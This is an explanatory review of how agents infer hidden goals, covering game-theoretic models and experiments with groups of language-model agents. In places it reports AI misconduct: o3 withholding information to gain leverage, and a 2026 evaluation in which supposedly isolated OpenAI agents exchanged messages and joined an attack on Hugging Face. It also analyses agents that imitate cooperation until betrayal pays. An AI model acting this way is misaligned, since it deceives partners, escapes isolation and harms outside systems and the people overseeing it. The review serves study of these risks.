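Good behaviour soon rules out a plain defector, but a reciprocator remains exactly five times as likely as an imitator, however long the record. Suppose the neighbour then asks to borrow a digger. The farmer gains 1 by lending it to a reciprocator and loses 6 by lending it to an imitator, who will keep it. The farmer should therefore lend only if the neighbour is at least 85.7% likely to be a reciprocator, but no record of good behaviour can raise that probability above 83.3%.

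A selfish agent can score higher by imitating a cooperative one. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a grim-trigger player, an agent that always defects gets 5 + 9 = 14, while one that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects gets 27 + 5 = 32. The grim-trigger player also scores higher against the imitator, 27 rather than 9, so a selfish partner can be much better to play with if it has a reason to hide its type. Such a partner is dangerous when a single betrayal does more harm than all the earlier cooperation did good.

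### Beliefs about beliefs

If the neighbour is also trying to work out the farmer's type, the neighbour's next move depends on what the neighbour has concluded. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) represents this with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP). The agent holds beliefs about the physical state and about models of the other agents, and a model can include the other agent's own beliefs. To update its beliefs, the agent considers what the others may have observed and how that would have changed their beliefs, then weighs these possibilities against its own observations.

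The farmer's belief is partly about the neighbour's belief, which is partly about the farmer's, in an infinite regress. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes finitely nested models as the computable version. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and each further level adds beliefs about the level below. Simple rules such as tit-for-tat can also serve as models of a partner.

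Even a few levels require a lot of computation. Suppose the channel is either clear or silted and the farmers round every probability to the nearest tenth. A level-0 neighbour has 11 possible beliefs, so a level-1 farmer must assign probabilities to 22 combinations of channel and neighbour. The level-1 farmer therefore has about 44 million possible beliefs, and a level-2 farmer must consider about 89 million combinations. This count leaves out differences in goals and abilities.

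Stopping at a fixed level also makes an agent vulnerable to anyone who reasons one level further. Suppose a level-0 water thief always goes to the upper gate. A level-1 guard waits there, a level-2 thief goes to the lower gate, and a level-3 guard waits at the lower gate. The level-3 guard would miss the level-0 thief. Each agent in this sequence always picks the same gate, whereas in equilibrium the thief and the guard would each choose between the gates with equal probability.

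Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, calls exact solutions infeasible in all but the simplest settings. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory interactive POMDPs need and the computation needed to update beliefs both grow exponentially with the number of agents. An approximate method from 2014 produced good solutions for an agent interacting with four others when the problem had no special structure to exploit. Interactive POMDPs can describe almost everything the argument for richer models requires, but they are weak evidence for its fifth premise, that usable richer models exist.

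### Private values and a trade that fails

Hidden goals can prevent cooperation even between two agents in a single transaction with nothing else to learn. Suppose one farmer owns a season's spare water and a neighbour might buy it. Each knows what the water is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 coins. A trade can benefit both whenever the buyer values the water more than the seller does. If all such trades took place, the average combined gain would be 16.7 coins per season, counting seasons without a trade as zero.

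In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can secure all these trades if the parties act in their own interest, either can walk away after learning their own value, and no outsider adds money. The proof rests on what it costs to make honesty worthwhile:

1. A buyer who values the water at 61 can pretend to value it at 60. This buyer would trade just as often as a real 60 and gain one coin more from each trade.
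2. An honest 61 must therefore expect to gain more than a 60 by at least the probability that a 60 trades, which is 0.6.
3. Adding up these steps from zero, a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/200. This averages 16.7 over all buyers.
4. The same reasoning applies to sellers, who also need 16.7 on average. Together they need 33.3 coins, but the trades create only 16.7.

The farmers must therefore give up some trades that would benefit both of them. With a fixed price of 50, they trade only if the buyer values the water above 50 and the seller values it below 50, and they get 75% of the possible gain. If the seller values it at 60 and the buyer at 80, they do not trade, although both would gain at a price of 70. The best procedure without a subsidy achieves 84% by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

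The theorem applies to independent values that can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and to people who care only about their average gain in money. Changing its conditions can make every beneficial trade possible:

| Change | Result for the farmers |
| --- | --- |
| The ranges do not overlap | If the buyer's value is always above 60 and the seller's always below 50, a price of 55 works every time |
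| Only a few values are possible | If the buyer's value is 40 or 80 and the seller's is 20 or 60, all equally likely, they can charge 40 when both values are low, 60 when both are high, and 50 when only the buyer's is high |
| Nobody can walk away | The farmers can sign a binding contract before they learn their values and share the average gain |
| An outsider contributes | A subsidy averaging 16.7 coins per season covers the shortfall |

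More traders also help. With a hundred buyers and a hundred sellers, about as many buyers value the water above 50 as sellers value it below 50, so a fixed price of 50 secures about 95% of the possible gain. The theorem is strong evidence that private goals can obstruct cooperation, but in this example cooperation is harder with two agents than with many.

### Learning to cooperate with a population

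Harsanyi's approach assumes that agents know which types exist and how common they are. An agent that joins an established group may instead have to learn from records of how its members treat one another. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) studies this problem, using the example of an AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons. An experienced and an inexperienced surgeon each get a payoff of 7 if both are cautious. If the experienced surgeon works fast, wrongly assuming that the partner is also experienced, the experienced surgeon gets at most 5.

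Private payoffs are a realistic assumption for such partners. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, an earlier version of their paper, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) point out that companies will not give one another's agents access to source code, and that people may be unable to describe their preferences fully in advance.

In the model, two agents play the same game for T rounds, and each agent's private type determines its payoffs. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make two assumptions about members of the population:

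- They are consistent. Against any partner, a member is very likely to have low external regret, so it does almost as well as the best fixed action.
- They are compatible. Any two members are very likely to do about as well as in a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

The AI agent aims to help its partner. Its altruistic regret is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lowest payoff the partner would get in any equilibrium of this kind.

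Consistency alone does not make this possible, even with unlimited data. Suppose two farmers each control the gate that waters the other's field. The neighbour gets 4 if the farmer sets the gate correctly and 2 otherwise, but the correct setting depends on a crop the farmer cannot see. The neighbour's own gate does not affect the neighbour's harvest, so how the neighbour sets it need not reveal anything about the crop. The farmer can only guess, and half the time the guess is wrong, which leaves the neighbour with 2 less in every round.

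Compatibility alone is not enough either, because members may recognise one another by a secret handshake and turn hostile to anyone who gets it wrong. With five actions and a six-round handshake, the AI agent needs about 51,000 recorded games before the paper's lower bound on its altruistic regret falls to 0.3% of the maximum over the remaining rounds. An eleven-round handshake raises this to about 52 million games. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a similar bound for populations that are both consistent and compatible, so assuming both properties cannot replace data about the particular population.

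They do greatly reduce the amount of data, however. The proposed strategy, imitate-then-commit, has three steps:

1. Use the records to imitate a member for the first m rounds.
2. Count how often each pair of actions occurred in those rounds. Choose one of the partner's actions at random in proportion to how often the partner took it.
3. For the rest of the game, mix actions in the proportions used when the partner took that action.

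A consistent partner will learn a good response to this fixed mixture. On average, the partner will then earn at least about as much as it did during the first m rounds. The agent needs to imitate only long enough for two compatible members to reach a good outcome.

The upper bound on the number of recorded games grows with N^(2(m+1)), where N is the number of actions. With three actions and m = 3, this factor is 6,561. Imitating a member through all of a 20-round game would raise it to about 1.1 × 10²⁰. The bound therefore becomes very large even for the short imitation phase if members take many rounds to settle into cooperation.

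The result covers only two players at a time, and the training records include both participants' types, which would often be unavailable in practice. The standard of success is also low in a social dilemma. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a population that always defects counts as compatible, and an AI agent has no altruistic regret if its partner receives the payoff for mutual defection.

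### Concealed loyalties

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly work against the rest. Researchers often use such games, including Werewolf and Avalon, to test the strategic abilities of language models, according to *EpiAgent* (2026), a paper on training these models to infer private information. In a simple five-player version, two players are traitors who know each other, and the three loyal players each know only their own role. The group sends small teams on missions, which any traitor on the team can secretly sabotage.

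A loyal player knows that the two traitors are among the other four players, which leaves six possible pairs. If two of those four go on a mission and it fails because of one act of sabotage, the loyal player can rule out only the pair that stayed behind. If the other five pairs remain equally likely, each member of the team is 60% likely to be a traitor, and each player who stayed behind is 40% likely. A successful mission rules out nobody, because traitors may hold back to gain trust.

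In a two-player hidden-role game, a loyal player who knows the number of traitors also knows whether the other player is one. In a ten-player game with four traitors, a loyal player starts with 126 possible sets of traitors. In larger games, evidence about one player also changes what a loyal player should believe about the rest, and the traitors can use their shared knowledge to support one another's lies. Hidden-role games therefore support the argument for models with both many agents and private information, since neither feature alone makes the traitors hard to identify.

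### Training language models to infer private information

Before each move in *EpiAgent*, a language model explicitly guesses the other player's private information from the interaction so far, then uses that guess to choose an action. The experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in two-player games. The environment secretly assigned each player a persona, such as a patient or urgent bargainer, because language models otherwise tend to behave alike and leave little to infer.

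The model trained by playing against itself, switching every ten updates between two goals:

- To improve its guesses, it received a higher reward when a guess made the next observation more likely. The model estimated this likelihood itself, so training did not require the true persona.
- To improve its actions, it received the game's reward plus a bonus for varied choices.

In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller had up to ten turns to agree on a price. Each had a private target and limit. A deal at a player's limit earned that player 0, and a deal at their target earned 1. If they failed to agree, both got 0. The other game was five rounds of Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

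Some of the rewards include a penalty of 3 for invalid moves, which could exaggerate the benefit of inference. In games without invalid moves, EpiAgent averaged 0.092 as the buyer, compared with 0.041 for a model that had similar training but no separate guessing step. In poker, it averaged 0.042 as the second player, compared with −0.026. Training the guesses also helped. Keeping the guessing step but training only the actions lowered the average reward from 0.321 to 0.204 as the seller and from 0.091 to 0.031 as the first player in poker.

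The experimenters then replaced the trained model's guesses with random personas or with the opponent's true persona. The opponent was an untrained model that reasoned in words before acting.

| Role | Random persona | Model's own guess | True persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Second player in poker | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
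| First player in poker | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

The model's own guesses gave it 72% to 80% of the benefit of knowing the truth in three of the four roles, but only 23% in the seller role. This is good evidence that the model used its guesses, since nothing else about it changed.

Only the bargaining game is relevant to cooperation, because poker is zero-sum. When two EpiAgents bargained, the buyer averaged 0.085 and the seller 0.283, compared with 0.023 and 0.238 for two models trained without the guessing step. Both sides did better, which suggests that inference helped them reach better agreements as well as outwit opponents. But the model infers only the other player's private information, not their beliefs, and the paper includes no games with more than two players.

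### When is behaviour enough?

An agent sees its partner's actions but never its goals or memories, so it should predict the actions directly if it has enough evidence about every situation it will face. If two partners would act identically after every history that could occur, an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. Prashant Doshi and colleagues use this idea to simplify interactive POMDPs. They group models of a partner that are likely to produce the same behaviour, keep a few representatives, and estimate the resulting error.

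Imitate-then-commit also needs no explicit estimate of the partner's goals once the game begins, but it assumes that the partner will learn a good response to whatever the agent does. A record of past actions may not be enough to confirm this assumption about how the partner reasons.

Behaviour is a poor guide when circumstances change in a way that the record does not cover. In each row of this table, both neighbours have worked every season so far:

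| First neighbour | Second neighbour | When they diverge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants a clear channel | Fears a fine for shirking | The fine ends |
| Works out of fixed habit | Learns from rewards | Shirking begins to pay |
| Has counted no defections | Has counted one | The farmer shirks once |
| Is a reciprocator | Imitates one | A betrayal becomes profitable enough |

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that data may fall far short of showing which model of another agent is right, especially when agents have reasons to hide private information. An agent that models others' goals still faces this difficulty because it has to infer those goals from behaviour, but a goal links behaviour in one situation to behaviour in another. If a neighbour kept working while the inspector was away, the farmer has some reason to expect the neighbour to keep working after the fine ends.

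An agent can sometimes get the evidence it needs by testing its partner. The newcomer could learn the partner's count by defecting once, but would lose 16 if the count were one. Tests are less useful against an imitator, who can pass any test where defecting would gain it less than the eventual betrayal. EpiAgent's training has the same limitation. It rewards two guesses equally if they predict the same next move, so it could not teach a model to distinguish a reciprocator from a perfect imitator before the imitator defects.

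## What happens when language-model agents interact in groups

In *EpiAgent*, language models bargained in pairs. Developers also run language-model agents in larger groups, where each agent reads messages, writes replies and may use software tools. Researchers can therefore test whether behaviour in pairs predicts behaviour in groups, but few have done so directly. Many experiments use only one group size, and most experiments that compare different sizes do not include pairs.

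### How language-model agents fit the formal models

A partially observable stochastic game can describe language-model agents, but several parts of the game become very large or hard to specify.

| Part of the game | With language-model agents |
| --- | --- |
| State | The task, plus every agent's model, instructions, conversation so far and private reasoning |
| Observation | The text that reaches one agent |
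| Action | Any text the agent can write, including commands to software tools |
| Type | The model, its owner's instructions and the owner's goals |
| Reward | Often just a sentence in the instructions, such as "maximise the team's revenue" |

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent's set of actions as open-ended, because an action can be any sequence of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. V-learning works with many agents because each one can try all of its own actions, but no agent could try 10⁹⁴ messages.

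Memory is easier to represent because a language model responds only to the text in its context. Its policy therefore has limited memory, like the policies Zhu and Lin studied. In a simple enough task, researchers can write the policy out in full. If two agents repeatedly choose between two words and remember their last five meetings, a full memory has only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents. Researchers can give the model each one and record how likely it is to choose each word.

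What counts as a reward is less certain than in the farmers' games. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that models' preferences are unclear, so researchers cannot assume that fictional money influences a model as real money influences a person. Even the number of agents can be ambiguous. Developers can copy an agent, split it into branches or retrain it, and a hundred copies with the same instructions might behave more like one agent than a hundred.

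Modelling a group of language models may require major simplifications. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, describe such a group as a partially observable stochastic game whose hidden state includes every agent's abilities. Agents act only by choosing which peer to consult, so each has one action per peer instead of 10⁹⁴ possible actions. Solving this game exactly is still NEXP-hard, so the researchers replace it with a separate, simpler learning problem for each agent.

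### What two agents lose by splitting a task

In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues measured how much worse two agents do when they have to share information than one agent that has all of it. They tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 tasks, in two main conditions:

- One agent received the whole problem, answered it and then had a chance to revise the answer.
- Two copies of the same model each received part of the information. They exchanged messages until one submitted an answer, up to a limit of 50 exchanges.

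Neither copy could solve a task with only its own part, but the tasks were easy for a single agent that had all the parts. The collaboration tax is the single agent's average score minus the pair's, with each average taken across 50 attempts.

Unlike the two rescuers, these agents could talk freely, so an ideal pair would score as well as one agent working alone. One partner could send all its information to the other, which could then solve the problem. In practice, pairs did worse for the vast majority of combinations of model and task. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, and the strongest lost less. Every model's score fell most on spatial tasks such as finding a path, where partners can easily use different coordinates. Scores fell less on questions about relationships, and least on tasks such as assigning items under a set of constraints.

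Sun and colleagues found four common faults in the failed conversations. Agents stated facts that neither had received, did not ask for facts they lacked, answered without combining both sets of information, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding an instruction about each fault to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss. This suggests that poor communication causes much of the loss, since the instructions gave the models no new ability to solve the problems.

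When the experimenters paired two different models, the pair's tax was closer to the stronger model's tax than to the average of the two models' taxes.

Splitting the information between two agents made them do worse, even though they shared a goal, could communicate without penalty and, in most tests, were identical. In a larger group, an agent may also have to find out who has the missing information, which it would already know in a pair, and deal with requests from several others.

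### Free help in groups of ten and twenty

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds. The experimenters divided 100 pieces of information among the agents, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held each piece, and agents could send as many requests and pieces as they liked. They could see one another's revenue but not private reasoning.

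An agent kept any piece it sent, so it lost nothing by sharing. However, each agent earned revenue only from tasks it submitted itself, so sharing brought it no direct reward. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

Agents play this game almost perfectly if each one requests everything it lacks, sends everything that others request and submits each task as soon as it can. A program following this rule completed 204 tasks on average. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the program's output with the same number of agents. In one automated condition, the system made all the requests, and in the other it fulfilled all the agents' requests.

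| Model | Normal play, 10 agents | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing | Normal play, 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 27 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 |

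OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system shared information for them and badly when they had to share it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models mainly failed to cooperate, whereas a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated but often failed to request what it needed or submit its tasks.

There is strong evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its private reasoning entries contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

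The same conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini. In normal play it fulfilled 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its reasoning entries contained such language. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system began sending requests to every agent that held a missing piece, perhaps because it struggled with the number of messages.

Doubling the group to 20 agents mostly preserved the ranking of the models. Only DeepSeek-R1 changed position relative to the others, falling from fourth to sixth, and its output varied widely between runs. Results with 10 agents therefore predicted the ranking with 20 fairly well, but they were less reliable for predicting a model's score, since Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51% of perfect play.

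Yadav and colleagues report a larger drop in "pipeline efficiency", the share of tasks that agents submit once they have all the necessary information. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it falls from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with 20. But every model's 20-agent figure equals the number of tasks it completed divided by 400, the expected maximum, while the ten-agent figures do not follow this formula. The two sets of figures therefore seem to measure different things, and the comparison with perfect play is more reliable.

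Sun and colleagues found that more capable models lost less by working together in pairs. Among the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested in larger groups, general capability had almost no correlation with output (r = 0.16). This comparison is limited because Yadav and colleagues did not test pairs, the two studies used different tasks, and eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Even so, someone choosing models for a group of ten would have little reason to rely on a ranking from pairs.

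### Finding a reliable partner

Yadav and colleagues gave their agents a directory, but agents from different owners may have to learn for themselves which partners are useful. Choi and colleagues began with a simple version of this problem, in which a language model repeatedly delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model saw only their past results. They ran the experiment 30 times for each of three models, with 50 rounds per run.

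All three models, including GPT-5, usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was the worse one. Early results are a poor guide when the peers are this similar. An agent that tried each peer once and then stuck with whichever did better, choosing at random if they tied, would pick the worse peer 45% of the time. Sticking with the worse peer would mean only five fewer correct answers over 50 rounds on average, but the loss would be larger if the peers differed more.

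The experimenters then tested two kinds of group:

| | Different information | Different abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B |
| What was hidden | Which passages of evidence the others held | How capable the others were |
| Task | Questions that needed two relevant passages out of ten | Difficult mathematics and science questions |
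| Rounds of discussion per question | 5 | 3 |

In each round, an agent chose a peer, read its answer and could revise its own. The main measure was regret, the reward an agent lost by not choosing the best available peer. Agents told to balance trying new peers with using good ones still tended to choose the same peer repeatedly. In the group whose members had different information, they did worse than agents that chose peers at random, because the peers with the relevant passages changed from question to question. In the group whose members had different abilities, GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions on the science questions.

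Choi and colleagues obtained better results when their method, MACE, chose the peer instead of the language model. MACE estimates how useful each peer would be and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries peers whose usefulness is still uncertain. The estimate uses past success and how much a peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own and from the others'. MACE needs feedback on whether answers were correct, which is often unavailable in practice.

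The same fault, settling on a peer too early, appeared with two peers and in groups of four and ten. This is some evidence that small tests can reveal problems that also occur in larger groups. But the tasks changed along with the number of agents, so the study cannot show whether the fault gets worse as groups grow.

### Larger populations that still meet in pairs

A population can grow without changing how many agents interact at once. On the irrigation channel, a hundred farmers might all share one pool of water, or they might meet in pairs to exchange tools. Adding farmers would increase the number who interact at once in the first case, but not in the second.

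Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of agents that meet in pairs. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. Their scores rise if the words match and fall if they don't, and neither word is better. Each agent remembers its own last few meetings but cannot see anyone else's. The researchers tested four models, one per population, and measured how often a population settled on each word.

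The populations ranged from two agents to about 10,000. The simulations used each language model's choice probabilities, recorded for every possible memory, rather than running a model for each agent. Direct runs of the language models closely matched the simulations.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. In a small population, a word that gets an early lead by chance quickly fills most agents' memories, so the group can settle on either word. Chance matters less in a large population, where a small tendency in the model's behaviour usually decides the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew.

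Pairs of agents sometimes favoured a different word from larger populations. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". When the choice was between two other words, two Llama agents settled on the same word every time, as larger populations did. So the population size at which the outcome becomes reliable depends on both the model and the words.

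The agents' rule for choosing words did not change with the population, only the outcome did. Flint and colleagues show this with a mean-field equation for very large populations:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Everything in the equation comes from meetings between two agents. A full record of how a model behaves in pairs, including after histories that a single pair might rarely produce, therefore predicts what a large population will do. The final result of a game between two agents does not.

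An earlier study of the same game, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), shows why testing an agent alone can be misleading. Agents that seemed unbiased in their first choice became biased once they had built up different memories.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined how strongly agents follow majority opinion in populations of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, using three models and three pairs of opinions. This tendency stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger populations. A test with 20 agents would therefore have been a reasonable guide to 500, but the comparison did not include groups of two agents.

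### Larger groups that act at once

When many agents act together, adding one can change everybody's incentives. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in three social dilemmas. Calling a language model for every move would have been expensive, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. They instructed each model to be either "Collective", putting the group first, or "Selfish", putting itself first.

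Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 programs per attitude for each game. In each of 20 rounds, a program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. It had no access to the other players' identities, attitudes or programs, so it could not retaliate against a particular defector.

Some strategies that worked in small groups failed in larger ones. In a game about a shared resource, such as a forest, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever their mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, even when every program had the Collective attitude, Gemini's scored only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). All-Collective groups of Claude's or GPT's programs did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have chosen Gemini for this game and got the worst result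 at 64.

The experimenters also simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and copy their choice of model and attitude. The models could therefore mix freely. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results were much worse in large groups:

| Game | Group result, groups of 4 | Group result, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
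| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of Collective users, who then do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, a randomly formed group of four has a 6% chance of being entirely Collective, while a group of 64 has almost no chance.

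The incentives also changed with group size, as they did for the farmers who shared a public good. Here the group shares twice the total contribution, so a player who contributes 1 loses 0.5 on net in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. With two players the loss would be zero and there would be no dilemma, so a two-player test under these rules could not have predicted the result. The experiment shows that larger groups can do worse, but not whether the models would behave differently in a larger group if the incentives stayed the same.

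Keeping the individual return constant avoids this problem. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) used a public-goods game in which contributors got back 0.4 for each unit they contributed, whatever the group size. It compared groups of three, four and six within a community of 12, and groups of four and eight within a community of 16. The main effects of its treatments were largely the same at each size, though the effect of asking agents what they expected others to do showed signs of weakening in the largest groups. These results describe how the treatments changed behaviour and do not show that larger groups contributed as much as smaller ones.

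Other studies found that the effect of group size depended on the task:

- *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a guessing game in which players received feedback only about the group's combined result. Larger groups of people and of language models both did worse, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people helped their group by never changing their guess, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no language-model agent did this.
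- *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely agents' understanding of their task agreed. In a trading task that required agents to track many partners, agreement fell as groups grew. In an investment task it rose, but only because more agents chose to invest privately to avoid exploitation. Greater agreement therefore meant less cooperation.
- *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five on a reasoning puzzle. Average final scores were 0.789 and 0.798, a difference too small to be reliable.

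Without a two-agent condition, these studies can only show whether results from one group predict results from another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended a two-player testing framework to three players, which it notes is the smallest group in which coalitions can form. A more direct test would run the same model on the same task with two, three and more agents while keeping individual incentives constant. Even then, a larger group might do worse only because accidents add up, as they did for the farmers, and not because any agent behaves differently.

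### What group benchmarks add

A benchmark can provide useful evidence about groups without varying their size. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, tested whether language-model agents could use a common resource sustainably. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Later findings are mixed on whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that such models free-ride more in public-goods games, but *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found no clear difference on average across six games.

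Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models in games, usually with ten copies of one model split into two groups of five. In one game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort in either group, minus their own. If all ten players choose 10, each gets 10, but if one chooses 0 instead, the other nine lose 10 each. The researchers then asked teams of the same models to analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget.

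Models that made more effort in this game later produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. Behaviour in a simple game therefore predicted team performance on a more realistic task, but both settings involved groups. Group size had no clear effect in the games, although Kumar and colleagues tested only a narrow range.

Contests test a greater variety of agents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on one that attracted 944 agents from 76 teams and produced 29,571 games. Its four games had two, three, four and six players:

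| Game | Players | What players had to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Where the opponent would send troops |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Whether the others would keep their promises |
| Codenames | 4 | Which words a teammate's clue meant |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Who was secretly working against the group |

Opponents often came from different developers, which made these games closer to the open settings that motivate richer models than games between copies of the same agent. But the rules, incentives and hidden information changed along with the number of players, so comparing scores across games cannot isolate the effect of group size. Rankings in Secret Mafia were also unreliable because some agents made many invalid moves, and others could do well just by outlasting them.

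*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that rated agents across language-based social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (2026) compares methods of sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game and two other dilemmas. One method is reputation, where agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' past interactions. Such benchmarks could help test whether a method that works in pairs also works in groups.

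### Copies, prompts and deployment

Many of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which can hide how the agents make decisions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) argues that, in a game where agents contribute to avoid a shared disaster, the behavior of a group of copies does not always show whether they are adapting to the risk or following a fixed rule. When each agent was told that only its own payoff mattered, just one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

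Copies are still a realistic test of some systems, because a developer can easily run thousands of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the website Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Perrault and Wilder note that some agents seemed to give up their own chance of success to help the group. These agents might have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped only because copies had the same goals. Copies may also predict one another more easily.

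To distinguish such explanations, Perrault and Wilder propose changing one incentive at a time, and they illustrate this with pairs of different models. In one scenario, a model has 9 credits, must pay 10 at the end of the round, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. Its partner has 20 credits. The model chooses which tasks both will do, and therefore how much each earns. The partner never learns about the choice, so any generosity is hard to explain as an attempt to earn a favour in return.

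Researchers concluded that different models cooperated for different reasons. A test on one pair may therefore predict how a group behaves only if the reason for cooperating still applies. A model that helps to get a favour in return may stop helping in an anonymous group, while one that helps to make the group succeed may continue.

The same experiment supports the objection that results depend on prompts. Perrault and Wilder found that rewording the description of the task or the agent's role could dramatically change the agent's behaviour. *SODE* (2026) reports that telling agents to expect a long interaction made group cooperation more robust. Some findings are less sensitive to prompts. The study of conventions obtained similar results with different prompts and labels, and Kumar and colleagues found that an alternative prompt template had no effect.

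Newer models also now outperform many of those tested, including o3 and GPT-4o. If the trend in Sun and colleagues' results continues, newer models should lose less when they work in pairs. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in groups of ten, because o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini in Yadav and colleagues' tests.

Simulations can make cooperation look easier or harder than it would be in deployment. Yadav and colleagues left out communication costs and conflicting incentives, so they expect cooperation to be harder in practice. Willis and colleagues left out communication and reputation, both of which might help real groups cooperate. In their simulations, users also copied whatever earned the most, with no brand loyalty or switching costs. The researchers therefore present their results as a sign of possible risks, not predictions of what deployed agents will do.

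## What two-agent models are still good for, and how far research has moved

Experiments with groups of language-model agents often change the task and the incentives along with the number of agents, so a result can have several explanations. In a model with two agents and a few parameters, a researcher can change one thing at a time. For example, when Weis and colleagues told their learners what kind of partner they had, without changing the mixture of partners, cooperation turned into defection.

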